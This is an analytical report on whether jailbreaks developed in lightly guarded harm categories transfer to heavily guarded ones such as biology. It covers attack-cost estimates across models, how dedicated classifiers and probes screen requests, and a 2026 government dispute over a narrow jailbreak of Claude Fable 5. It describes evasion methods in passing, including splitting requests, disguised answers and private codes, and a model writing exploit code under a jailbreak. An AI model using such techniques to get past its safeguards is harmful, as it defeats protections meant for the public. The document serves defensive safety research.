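This sharp threshold affects any count of how many domains an attack covers. An attack that works on 54 cyber requests and 53 explosives requests counts as universal only in cyber, although it would be almost as useful for explosives.

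### What a universal jailbreak costs

Timm and colleagues estimated what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak. Their imagined attacker tries the attacks in random order, tests each on 8 requests and discards those that fail on more than half. The attacker then tests each survivor on 95 more requests, to be reasonably sure that it is reliable, and stops at the first one that passes. In outline, the expected cost is

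cost = c × (8 + 95s) × N × D

where c is the average price of an attempt, s is the share of attacks that pass the first test, and N is the average number of attacks the attacker goes through per success. D is a correction for near-duplicates. Ten variants of one idea amount to a single weakness, which is harder to find than ten unrelated ones, so D rises above 1 when the successful attacks resemble each other.

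Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, 5% of attacks pass the first test, and 1 in 100 attacks is universal. The attacker makes an average of 12.75 attempts per attack, or 1,275 for 100 attacks, which cost $25.50. If D is 2, the estimate doubles to $51.

When no attack succeeds, the formula gives no finite cost, so Timm and colleagues give a lower bound. Even if 1,000 attacks all fail, the true success rate could be about 3 in 1,000. The bound is the cost of finding a successful attack at that rate, which is $14,200 in every such case.

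The estimates cover only the fees for using the model and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They also depend on the details of the search. As the size of the first test varied from 1 to 30 requests, the median cost for Grok 4.5 ranged from $122 to $323, but the ranking of the models never changed.

### Four weak domains and one strong one

No attack in either sample was universal in any domain on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (6.3%) were universal in at least one domain, compared with 385 of the specialist's attacks (77%). On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 (1.8%) and 231 (46%), respectively.

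The estimated costs by domain show where the two weaker models were vulnerable:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

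By these estimates, a universal jailbreak for biology would cost at least 69 times as much as one for cyber on Grok 4.5 and at least 24 times as much on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ratios are roughly in line with the thirtyfold difference in hours that Davies described for an earlier model.

The order of the four weak domains is much less certain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists a cost of only $24 for cyber on Grok 4.5, although cyber is the most expensive of that model's weak domains in the table. The $24 figure probably comes from a simpler calculation that Timm and colleagues also describe, dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found.

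The announcement also states that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". The full paper doesn't support this. It gives $58 as the cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and no attack was universal in biology on that model.

Biology may look strong only because the judges were worse at recognising successful attacks there. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the judges had missed 33% of the real successes in biology, compared with 11% in cyber. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biological request would score only about 67% and fall short of the threshold.

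But the judges also missed 27% of successes in explosives, so an attack that always worked would score only 73%, and attacks still passed there on both models. Strong attacks presumably draw out fuller answers, which the judges are less likely to miss. Biology was therefore probably much better protected than the other domains, though the judges may have missed a few attacks that should have passed.

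### How many domains each attack covered

The random attacks that were universal mostly worked in only one domain. The specialist's attacks were more likely to work in three or more.

The specialist's attacks seem to have passed in more domains because they were stronger. A random combination often includes techniques that do nothing or even lower the success rate, so it may only just pass in the domain where the model is weakest. The specialist left those techniques out. Its attacks also did best where the random attacks had done best. Across the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini, the two samples' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Timm and colleagues conclude that the specialist's attacks exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not uncover new ones.

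Some techniques raised success rates on both models in every domain, but others helped only in some domains.

The results for biology on Grok 4.5 bear most directly on whether a weak category gives an attacker leverage. An attacker who tried all 500 of the specialist's attacks in the other four domains would have found 385 universal jailbreaks, but none of them were universal in biology. The transfer ratio is undefined because the overall rate of universal jailbreaks in biology was also zero. Still, testing these attacks in the weak domains first would not have produced a universal jailbreak for biology, the strong one.

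An attack that did not count as universal might still have produced something useful. One that worked on half of the biological requests, for example, could be enough for an attacker with only a few questions.

The specialist's success is also indirect evidence about the effect of practice. The specialist's general experience raised the success rate on Grok 4.5 twelvefold without any tuning to the model. That experience must have come from attacking something else, so knowledge of jailbreaks can clearly carry over between models. It is unknown whether the experience came from lightly guarded harm categories, and it did not produce a universal jailbreak in biology on Grok 4.5.

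### Requests blocked before the model answers

Biology's strength on the two weaker models probably comes from separate systems that screen requests. Timm and colleagues sent all 360 requests without a jailbreak and recorded how often the developer's service rejected them before the model wrote anything. These are the averages for each domain:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
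|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

On both Gemini and Grok, biology was the only domain where the service blocked most requests and the only one where random search found no universal jailbreak. One would expect this if the other four domains relied mainly on refusal training and biology also had a dedicated safeguard.

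How often a service blocks direct requests is a poor guide to how well a domain resists attack, though. Grok's service rejected 39% of the chemical requests, yet chemistry was its cheapest domain to break in the main estimates. GPT-5.6 Sol's service rejected almost no chemical requests, yet no attack was universal in chemistry on that model. The table leaves out refusals by the model itself and any filters on its answers, which may matter more once an attacker disguises the request.

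The models could recognise harm even in the weak domains. When Timm and colleagues asked them to classify the 360 requests, Gemini labelled all of them harmful and Grok all but one, counting blocked requests as harmful. Without a jailbreak, Grok gave harmful help on only 15 requests, with ten tries at each, and Gemini on one. The attacks therefore mostly overcame refusals of requests that the models could identify as harmful when undisguised.

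### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 at the end of June 2026 and Grok 4.5 two weeks later. The change of model amounts to a natural experiment, since the researchers did not arrange it. Ten of the specialist's attacks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. The other four domains had about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more, and random search found more of them overall.

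SpaceXAI's model became harder to break in biology but showed no improvement in the other four domains, where hundreds of jailbreaks still worked. The improvement in biology therefore evidently did not depend on fixing the other domains. If attackers could simply reuse jailbreaks from the weak domains, biology should have remained vulnerable too. This pattern is what one would expect from a safeguard dedicated to biology.

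The comparison has weaknesses. Only ten of the 500 attacks (2%) worked in biology on Grok 4.3, so that domain was already hard to break. The ten may also have been variants of one or two ideas, which a single fix could have stopped. The two versions presumably differ in many other ways, and Timm and colleagues report blocking rates only for the newer one, so it isn't clear that a new or better filter caused the change. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if an attacker studied Grok 4.5's weak domains and designed new attacks for biology.

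### Two models with no strong domain

On some other models, a single technique works in every domain. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but each of three attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

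The most successful attack was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model. It worked on the new model without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a similar result six months later. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they used the same short piece of text each time. The technique worked in every domain they tested.

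Moonshot had treated the cyber domain differently, reducing the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This protection could survive a jailbreak, because getting past a refusal doesn't give a model skills it lacks. A high rate of compliance with cyber requests may therefore overstate how much help an attacker would get.

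The transfer ratios for these two models would be close to 1, even though the models might seem to be the clearest cases of cross-category transfer. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all three attacks already worked nearly every time in biology, so someone who wanted help with a biological weapon could target that category directly.

The results fit the evidence that refusals in different categories share a mechanism. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, refusals failed in every domain at once. On Grok 4.5, many attacks also worked in several domains, but refusals held in biology, probably because it had protection the other domains lacked. This comparison is rough because FAR.AI used different attacks and requests for the two open-weight models.

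### Chemical and biological results on newer models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has figures for models released since the leaderboard. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, measures how often a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. Some of its attacks consist of one message and others of a longer conversation. These are the results for three models from November 2026:

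| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

All three were slightly easier to break in biology than in chemistry, whereas Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easier to break in chemistry. The two benchmarks contain different requests, so these small differences don't show that biology is now less well protected, but they are a reason not to assume that it is always the best protected domain.

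A persistent attacker may succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, 24 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. But one success is much less than a universal jailbreak, and the published rates don't show whether the attacks that succeeded in chemistry also succeeded in biology.

Rates like these also depend on the model's setup. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* kept each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, using ordinary personality descriptions. One attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58% on Llama-2-7B, and another's fell from 54% to 2% on Llama-3.1-8B. These models are older and much smaller, but the result suggests caution about small differences between domains measured in a single setup.

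### Why prediction is not transfer

In Gray Swan's figures, the same model has the highest rate in both the chemical and biological domains, and another has the lowest in both. A model's rate in one domain therefore helps predict its rate in the other, but this doesn't show that the same attacks work in both.

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* makes such predictions for 79 models. The researchers sent each model 70 prompts from one category and converted the answers into numbers that reflect their meaning, so they could measure how similarly any two models behaved. To predict a model's attack success rate in another category, they averaged the rates of the five most similar models in that category.

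Adult-content prompts gave the most accurate predictions for other categories, but harmless prompts predicted about as well as prompts from a typical harmful category. An attacker can't reuse a harmless question as a jailbreak, but a model's answers to it are still informative because they reflect the model's general behaviour, which probably depends on how its developer trained it. Models that behave alike tend to be about equally vulnerable.

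An extreme example with invented numbers shows how prediction and transfer can come apart. Suppose researchers try the same 100 attacks on two models:

| Model | Work on adult content | Work on cybercrime | Work on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Careful | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The adult-content rate is twice the cybercrime rate on both models, so one predicts the other perfectly. Yet no attack works in both categories on either model, so the transfer ratio is zero. An attacker with all 40 adult-content jailbreaks for the careless model would have none that worked on cybercrime.

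Predictions can also fail when one category has its own protection. Grok 4.5 resisted attacks in biology better than its results in the other four domains would suggest. The prediction study counted provider blocks as refusals and did not separate dedicated safeguards from refusal training. The models it names, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also older than those on the leaderboard. Its method may work less well for models with strong dedicated safeguards.

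## Classifiers that guard only the gravest categories

FAR.AI could observe the filters on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only from the outside. Anthropic has published how it builds and tests a dedicated safeguard, using a method it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The published detail is enough to estimate what an attacker would gain by reusing jailbreaks from weaker categories.

### From written rules to training data

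*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with written rules on restricted and permitted content, like those behind Fable 5's biology classifier. Anthropic also calls these rules a "constitution", but they are separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. In the version for chemical weapons, the restricted topics include producing or obtaining certain toxic chemicals, and the permitted ones include school chemistry and household cleaning products. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of the research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the example that the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

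The researchers then turned the rules into training data using a language model trained to comply with any request, because an ordinary one would have refused to write the harmful examples. The model wrote requests on every listed topic, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed any accidental refusals. The researchers created more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added ordinary harmless requests.

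Training on examples from the list of permitted topics improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that rarely flags harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold for everything else.

### Screening requests and answers

The first version used two trained classifiers. One reads the user's request before Claude answers. The other reads the answer as Claude writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer.

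An answer written in a private code could look harmless to a classifier that checks only the answer. The researchers therefore also trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up such a code, whatever the subject.

Stopping an answer partway can still let harmful information through. In about 1.2% of test attacks, Claude had already written some before the system stopped it.

### Tests of the first version

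Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype with 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it.

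The best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues used this result to illustrate how partial protection can hinder a malicious project with many steps. They assumed that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. If 60% of answers are detailed and the rest half-detailed, each step succeeds 77% of the time. A ten-step project would then succeed about 7% of the time, compared with 60% if every answer were detailed. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, so the calculation only illustrates how quickly small reductions in the success rate of each step lower the chance of completing the project.

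An improved version guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

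The 4.4% is probably slightly too low. The researchers set the classifiers' thresholds using their collection of jailbreaks. The tests also judged complete answers, so they could miss harmful text that a user would see before the system stopped an answer.

The classifiers also affect chemists more than the average refusal rate suggests. In a sample of users' chemistry conversations, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On a set of very difficult chemistry exam questions, the classifiers wrongly flagged 26%.

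In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifier system that guarded against chemical weapons questions. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight test questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of their methods was a universal jailbreak, which here means a single technique that drew detailed answers to all eight questions, and that another was borderline.

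The participants had two advantages over real attackers. They learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them as attacks came in.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further tests. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless text, so the request classifier missed it. Others got Claude to disguise its answer, which then looked harmless to a classifier that checked the answer without the question. These tricks often made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another.

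The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but needed about 50% more compute, so they added a first classifier that uses less compute to screen everything and pass on only what looks suspicious. The system can tolerate many false alarms from this first classifier because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal.

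In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of Claude's own activations. Claude has to compute these anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. When its score is high enough, the exchange classifier also reads the conversation, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic as suspicious, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. Fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges passed on would therefore have been refused.

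Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| System | Relative computing cost | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
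| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's final system adds only about 1% to computation, so computation is no longer much of a reason to limit such classifiers to a few categories. False alarms are probably the bigger obstacle. The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports is measured against the 0.38% figure from the 2025 paper. Compared with the older design in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

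The evidence that the final version is more robust is weaker than the table suggests. At the two-stage version's rate, testers would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about an even chance of finding one or none. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak for the eight questions. None of the paid testers found one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

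### OpenAI's biological safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also describes a fast check followed by a more careful one. A classifier first determines whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the two areas where OpenAI has deployed these safeguards. If it does, a second model, called a safety reasoner, identifies the type of threat and blocks high-risk answers. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, further classifiers monitor activations and can pause an answer while another check determines whether it is harmful. OpenAI also reviews accounts that reach set risk thresholds and can restrict or ban them.

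The system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set. The set included borderline material and ordinary user traffic, so the 5.2% it missed in biology is not a jailbreak success rate.

The model's own refusals are a separate safeguard from the classifiers. Without the classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most serious biology prompts, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 (95.8%). But it wrongly refused only 1.1% of harmless biology prompts, down from 8.3%. That trade is less risky for a developer when classifiers provide a second safeguard.

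GPT-6 Astra's safeguards build on the same system, and OpenAI reports that the model itself now resists biological jailbreaks better. The published jailbreak tests exclude the production classifiers, so they measure only the shared layer.

A category with a dedicated safeguard can still be weak. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests on GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. The institute's testers could see the safety reasoner's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, which real attackers cannot. This access may help explain why they succeeded where FAR.AI's ready-made attacks had failed. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

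### A model with two layers

An attack on a guarded category has to get past both layers. Let s be the chance that it gets past the shared layer, and let d be the chance that it gets past the dedicated safeguard, given that it has got past the shared layer. Then

chance of success = s × d

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, 86% of the attacks worked on Claude without classifiers, so s = 0.86. With classifiers, 4.4% worked, so

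d = 0.044 / 0.86 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Now suppose an attacker practises in the weak categories until they have jailbreaks that always overcome Claude's refusals. This raises s to 1, and the chance of success becomes 1 × 0.051, or about 5.1%. Even perfect jailbreaks from the weak categories would add only 0.7 percentage points.

The gain is small because s was already high. Raising s to 1 multiplies the chance of success by 1/s, which is only 1.16 in this case. The multiplier is larger for a model that refuses more reliably, as these examples with the same d show:

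| s | Success now | Success if s rises to 100% | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 2 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 5.1% | 10 |

Anthropic's figure for s is high partly because Sharma and colleagues kept only prompts that worked on a model without refusal training. A less carefully chosen set would have a lower s, and newer models may also resist more of these attacks. If s were lower, weak categories could give an attacker a large relative gain, but the chance of success would still not exceed d.

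Results were similar for prompts from participants in Anthropic's first test. About 16% of a sample of these prompts worked on a model without refusal training, 14% on ordinary Claude, 2% on Claude with the request classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Here d is 0.5/14, or 3.6%. Refusal training stopped only about an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, so removing it would raise success from 0.5% to about 0.6%. All the rates are low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards.

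A third estimate comes from OpenAI's tests on cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search. In early tests of the safeguards, the same attack succeeded on 10.0%, which gives a d of about 12%. Further mitigations reduced its success to zero. With neither blocking nor a jailbreak, the model solved 83.6% of the tasks, so its own refusals cannot have offered much protection on them, and an attacker would have gained almost nothing by bringing in a better way to overcome them.

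### When the layers fail together

The equation is always true because d counts only attacks that have got past the shared layer. Keeping d at 5.1% as s rises to 1 assumes independence, meaning that the attacks that newly overcome refusal evade the classifiers at the same rate as the earlier ones.

Without this assumption, the result could be quite different. Claude's refusals stopped 14% of the test prompts. If an attacker got all of those past the refusals, total success would stay at 4.4% if the classifiers caught every one, and rise to 4.4% + 14% = 18.4% if they missed every one. Entirely new attacks from a weak category could have a different d, and total success could then exceed 18.4%.

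The model and the classifier are most likely to fail together when the same trick works on both. For example, rewording a dangerous request to look innocent could mislead both. Many-shot prompts, which are openly harmful, were absent from the successful attacks on Anthropic's prototype. Some disguises may backfire, because the request classifier blocks attempts to set up a code.

OpenAI's figures show how often two checks can miss the same cases. In biology, its monitoring system caught 87.7% of cases from the prompt and 89.7% from the answer. If the misses were independent, both checks together would miss 12.3% × 10.3%, or about 1.3%. They missed 5.2%, four times as many. In cybersecurity, independent checks would have missed about 5%, but the system missed 19.4%. The calculation assumes that both checks covered the same examples. Some overlap is expected when one system does both checks,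 and refusal training and a separate classifier should overlap less. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them.

Anthropic's probe may be less independent of Claude's refusals than an external classifier would be, because it reads Claude's own activations. A jailbreak that weakens the model's internal recognition of harm could weaken the probe too. One that suppresses refusal but leaves recognition intact, as the DAN role-play prompt did in the work on internal signals, would probably still trigger the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with an external classifier's. That helps explain why combining the probe with an external classifier works well, but it doesn't show whether the probe and Claude's refusals fail on the same attacks.

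### Practice where the classifier does not look

A jailbreak that works for fraud has overcome the model's refusals, but the chemical weapons classifier was trained on different data. Sharma and colleagues built it from a version of Claude trained only to predict text. Starting from a model with refusal training made the classifier less accurate, probably because such training teaches a broader notion of harm than the one in the rules on chemical weapons.

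The classifier's training data labelled phishing, counterfeiting and Ponzi schemes as harmless. The classifier should therefore let a fraud request through with or without a jailbreak, so a jailbreak that succeeds on fraud is not evidence that the same framing would get a question about nerve agents through.

GPT-5.6's safety reasoner checks conversations more carefully than the first classifier does, but it doesn't run on a conversation about fraud if the classifier correctly finds that the conversation has nothing to do with biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

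Anthropic's rule against private codes is an exception because it applies to every subject. An attacker practising on fraud could learn which codes the request classifier blocks. That could help against the chemical weapons safeguard, though it wouldn't reveal how the classifier evaluates chemistry.

Weak categories can still supply a jailbreak for the model's refusals, which an attacker can combine with a separate method for getting past the classifier. The jailbreak is much easier to develop than the classifier method, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026). If developing the jailbreak takes about ten minutes, the time Davies gave for lightly guarded categories, having one ready-made would save only about 3% of the five hours for biological misuse.

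The institute also found that an automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, developed on a small number of questions, carried over to unseen questions about biological misuse. The researchers recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because such an attack is hard to stop by checking one interaction at a time.

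## The June 2026 dispute over a narrow jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

Some jailbreaks get past a dedicated safeguard for only a few kinds of request. In June 2026, one such jailbreak led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The dispute that followed was about how much a narrow jailbreak reveals about a model's safeguards as a whole.

### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers to block dangerous cyber requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations.

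Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities despite its classifiers. Amazon told senior officials on Thursday evening, according to Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence to give access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

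Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who was running a script that queried Fable 5 every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

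### What the Amazon researchers obtained

Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who said the company was not paying her. In her account, which Willison quotes, the researchers used code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the fixes. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

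The administration described a far more serious problem. It said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to "the full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the government offered little evidence for its own. Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that it had given no official explanation as of June 18. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks". He said that such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the old and new safeguards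 and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong".

The more detailed account is therefore probably more accurate, but it comes from Anthropic and an expert Anthropic chose to consult.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic set out its case in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* and developed it after the controls ended. The argument has four premises:

1. The technique reached only borderline cyber tasks.
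2. Weaker models that anyone could use were able to do the same things.
3. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of testing.
4. No developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak.

Anthropic concluded that a narrow jailbreak does not justify withdrawing a model. If the government treated narrow jailbreaks as grounds for withdrawal at every company, it would essentially halt new releases.

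The first premise fits most of what the researchers obtained, since finding and fixing bugs is everyday defensive work. It fits the exploit code less clearly. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block puts exploit development under "high-risk dual use", a more serious class than routine bug-finding. Moussouris regarded the scripts as tests of whether a fix works, but a script that triggers a flaw can also help an attacker.

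To test the second premise, Anthropic ran other models on the same tasks. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. This is good evidence that the researchers' results gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the vulnerabilities were simple, and tests on them would not show whether the technique also works on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe a trial on harder code.

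The third premise covers only cyber capabilities, not biology or any other harm category, because the June 12 statement describes a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities". Anthropic also expects that someone will eventually find such a jailbreak.

The fourth premise has wide support among security researchers. In *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, Park (2026) summarizes Wired's reporting that White House officials wanted Anthropic to block all jailbreaks before Fable 5 returned, a demand that experts considered impossible to meet.

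### How much one break reveals

If well-protected models also suffer narrow jailbreaks soon after release, finding one says little about whether a model is well protected. Suppose an official starts with a 20% suspicion that a new model's safeguards are weak overall. Weak safeguards always yield a narrow jailbreak in the first week, and strong ones do so 90% of the time. After a narrow jailbreak, the probability that the safeguards are weak is

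0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 22%

so the official should hardly change their mind. A universal jailbreak would be much more informative. If weak safeguards yield one in the first week 50% of the time and strong ones 2% of the time, finding one raises the probability to 86%.

These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on the 90% figure. Someone who thinks strong safeguards would yield a narrow jailbreak that quickly only 20% of the time should raise their estimate to 56%. So Anthropic and its critics could agree on every detail of the Amazon report and still disagree about what it implied.

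The Amazon jailbreak also provides very little evidence about other harm categories. It relied on the difference between reviewing code and fixing it, and the published accounts describe only cyber requests. Questions about pathogens have no obvious equivalent to that difference, and a separate classifier would screen them, so a technique this specific to code is unlikely to work there or in other categories.

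### The case for caution

Even a small chance that the safeguards are weak could justify a pause if the model behind them is dangerous enough. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so a complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards would give the public the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for trusted organisations. Officials also had to act before anyone had established how broadly the technique worked.

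Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk domains. They also object that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own models, often by unpublished rules, and have a commercial reason to grade them low. This objection applies to the first two premises, since Anthropic itself judged the tasks borderline and ran the comparison with weaker models. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

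Other critics focused on how quickly Fable 5's protections had failed. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of Anthropic's more dangerous model.

Part of the dispute was about how Anthropic and the government had dealt with each other, more than about safeguards. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns had led to the controls. A source close to the company replied that officials had given no details in their first call and had asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. If lost trust was a large part of the reason for the controls, their start and end are weak evidence of how secure the model was.

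Critics of the government thought the controls would harm defenders. Moussouris argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that Anthropic couldn't block them without making the model worse at fixing bugs. The extra false alarms from the new classifier suggest she was at least partly right. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

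### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's defence relies on distinguishing three kinds of jailbreak. Anthropic designs its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request in the safety margin, or sometimes an ambiguous one, but not the harmful requests that the classifiers are mainly meant to block. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks an entire class of them. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor.

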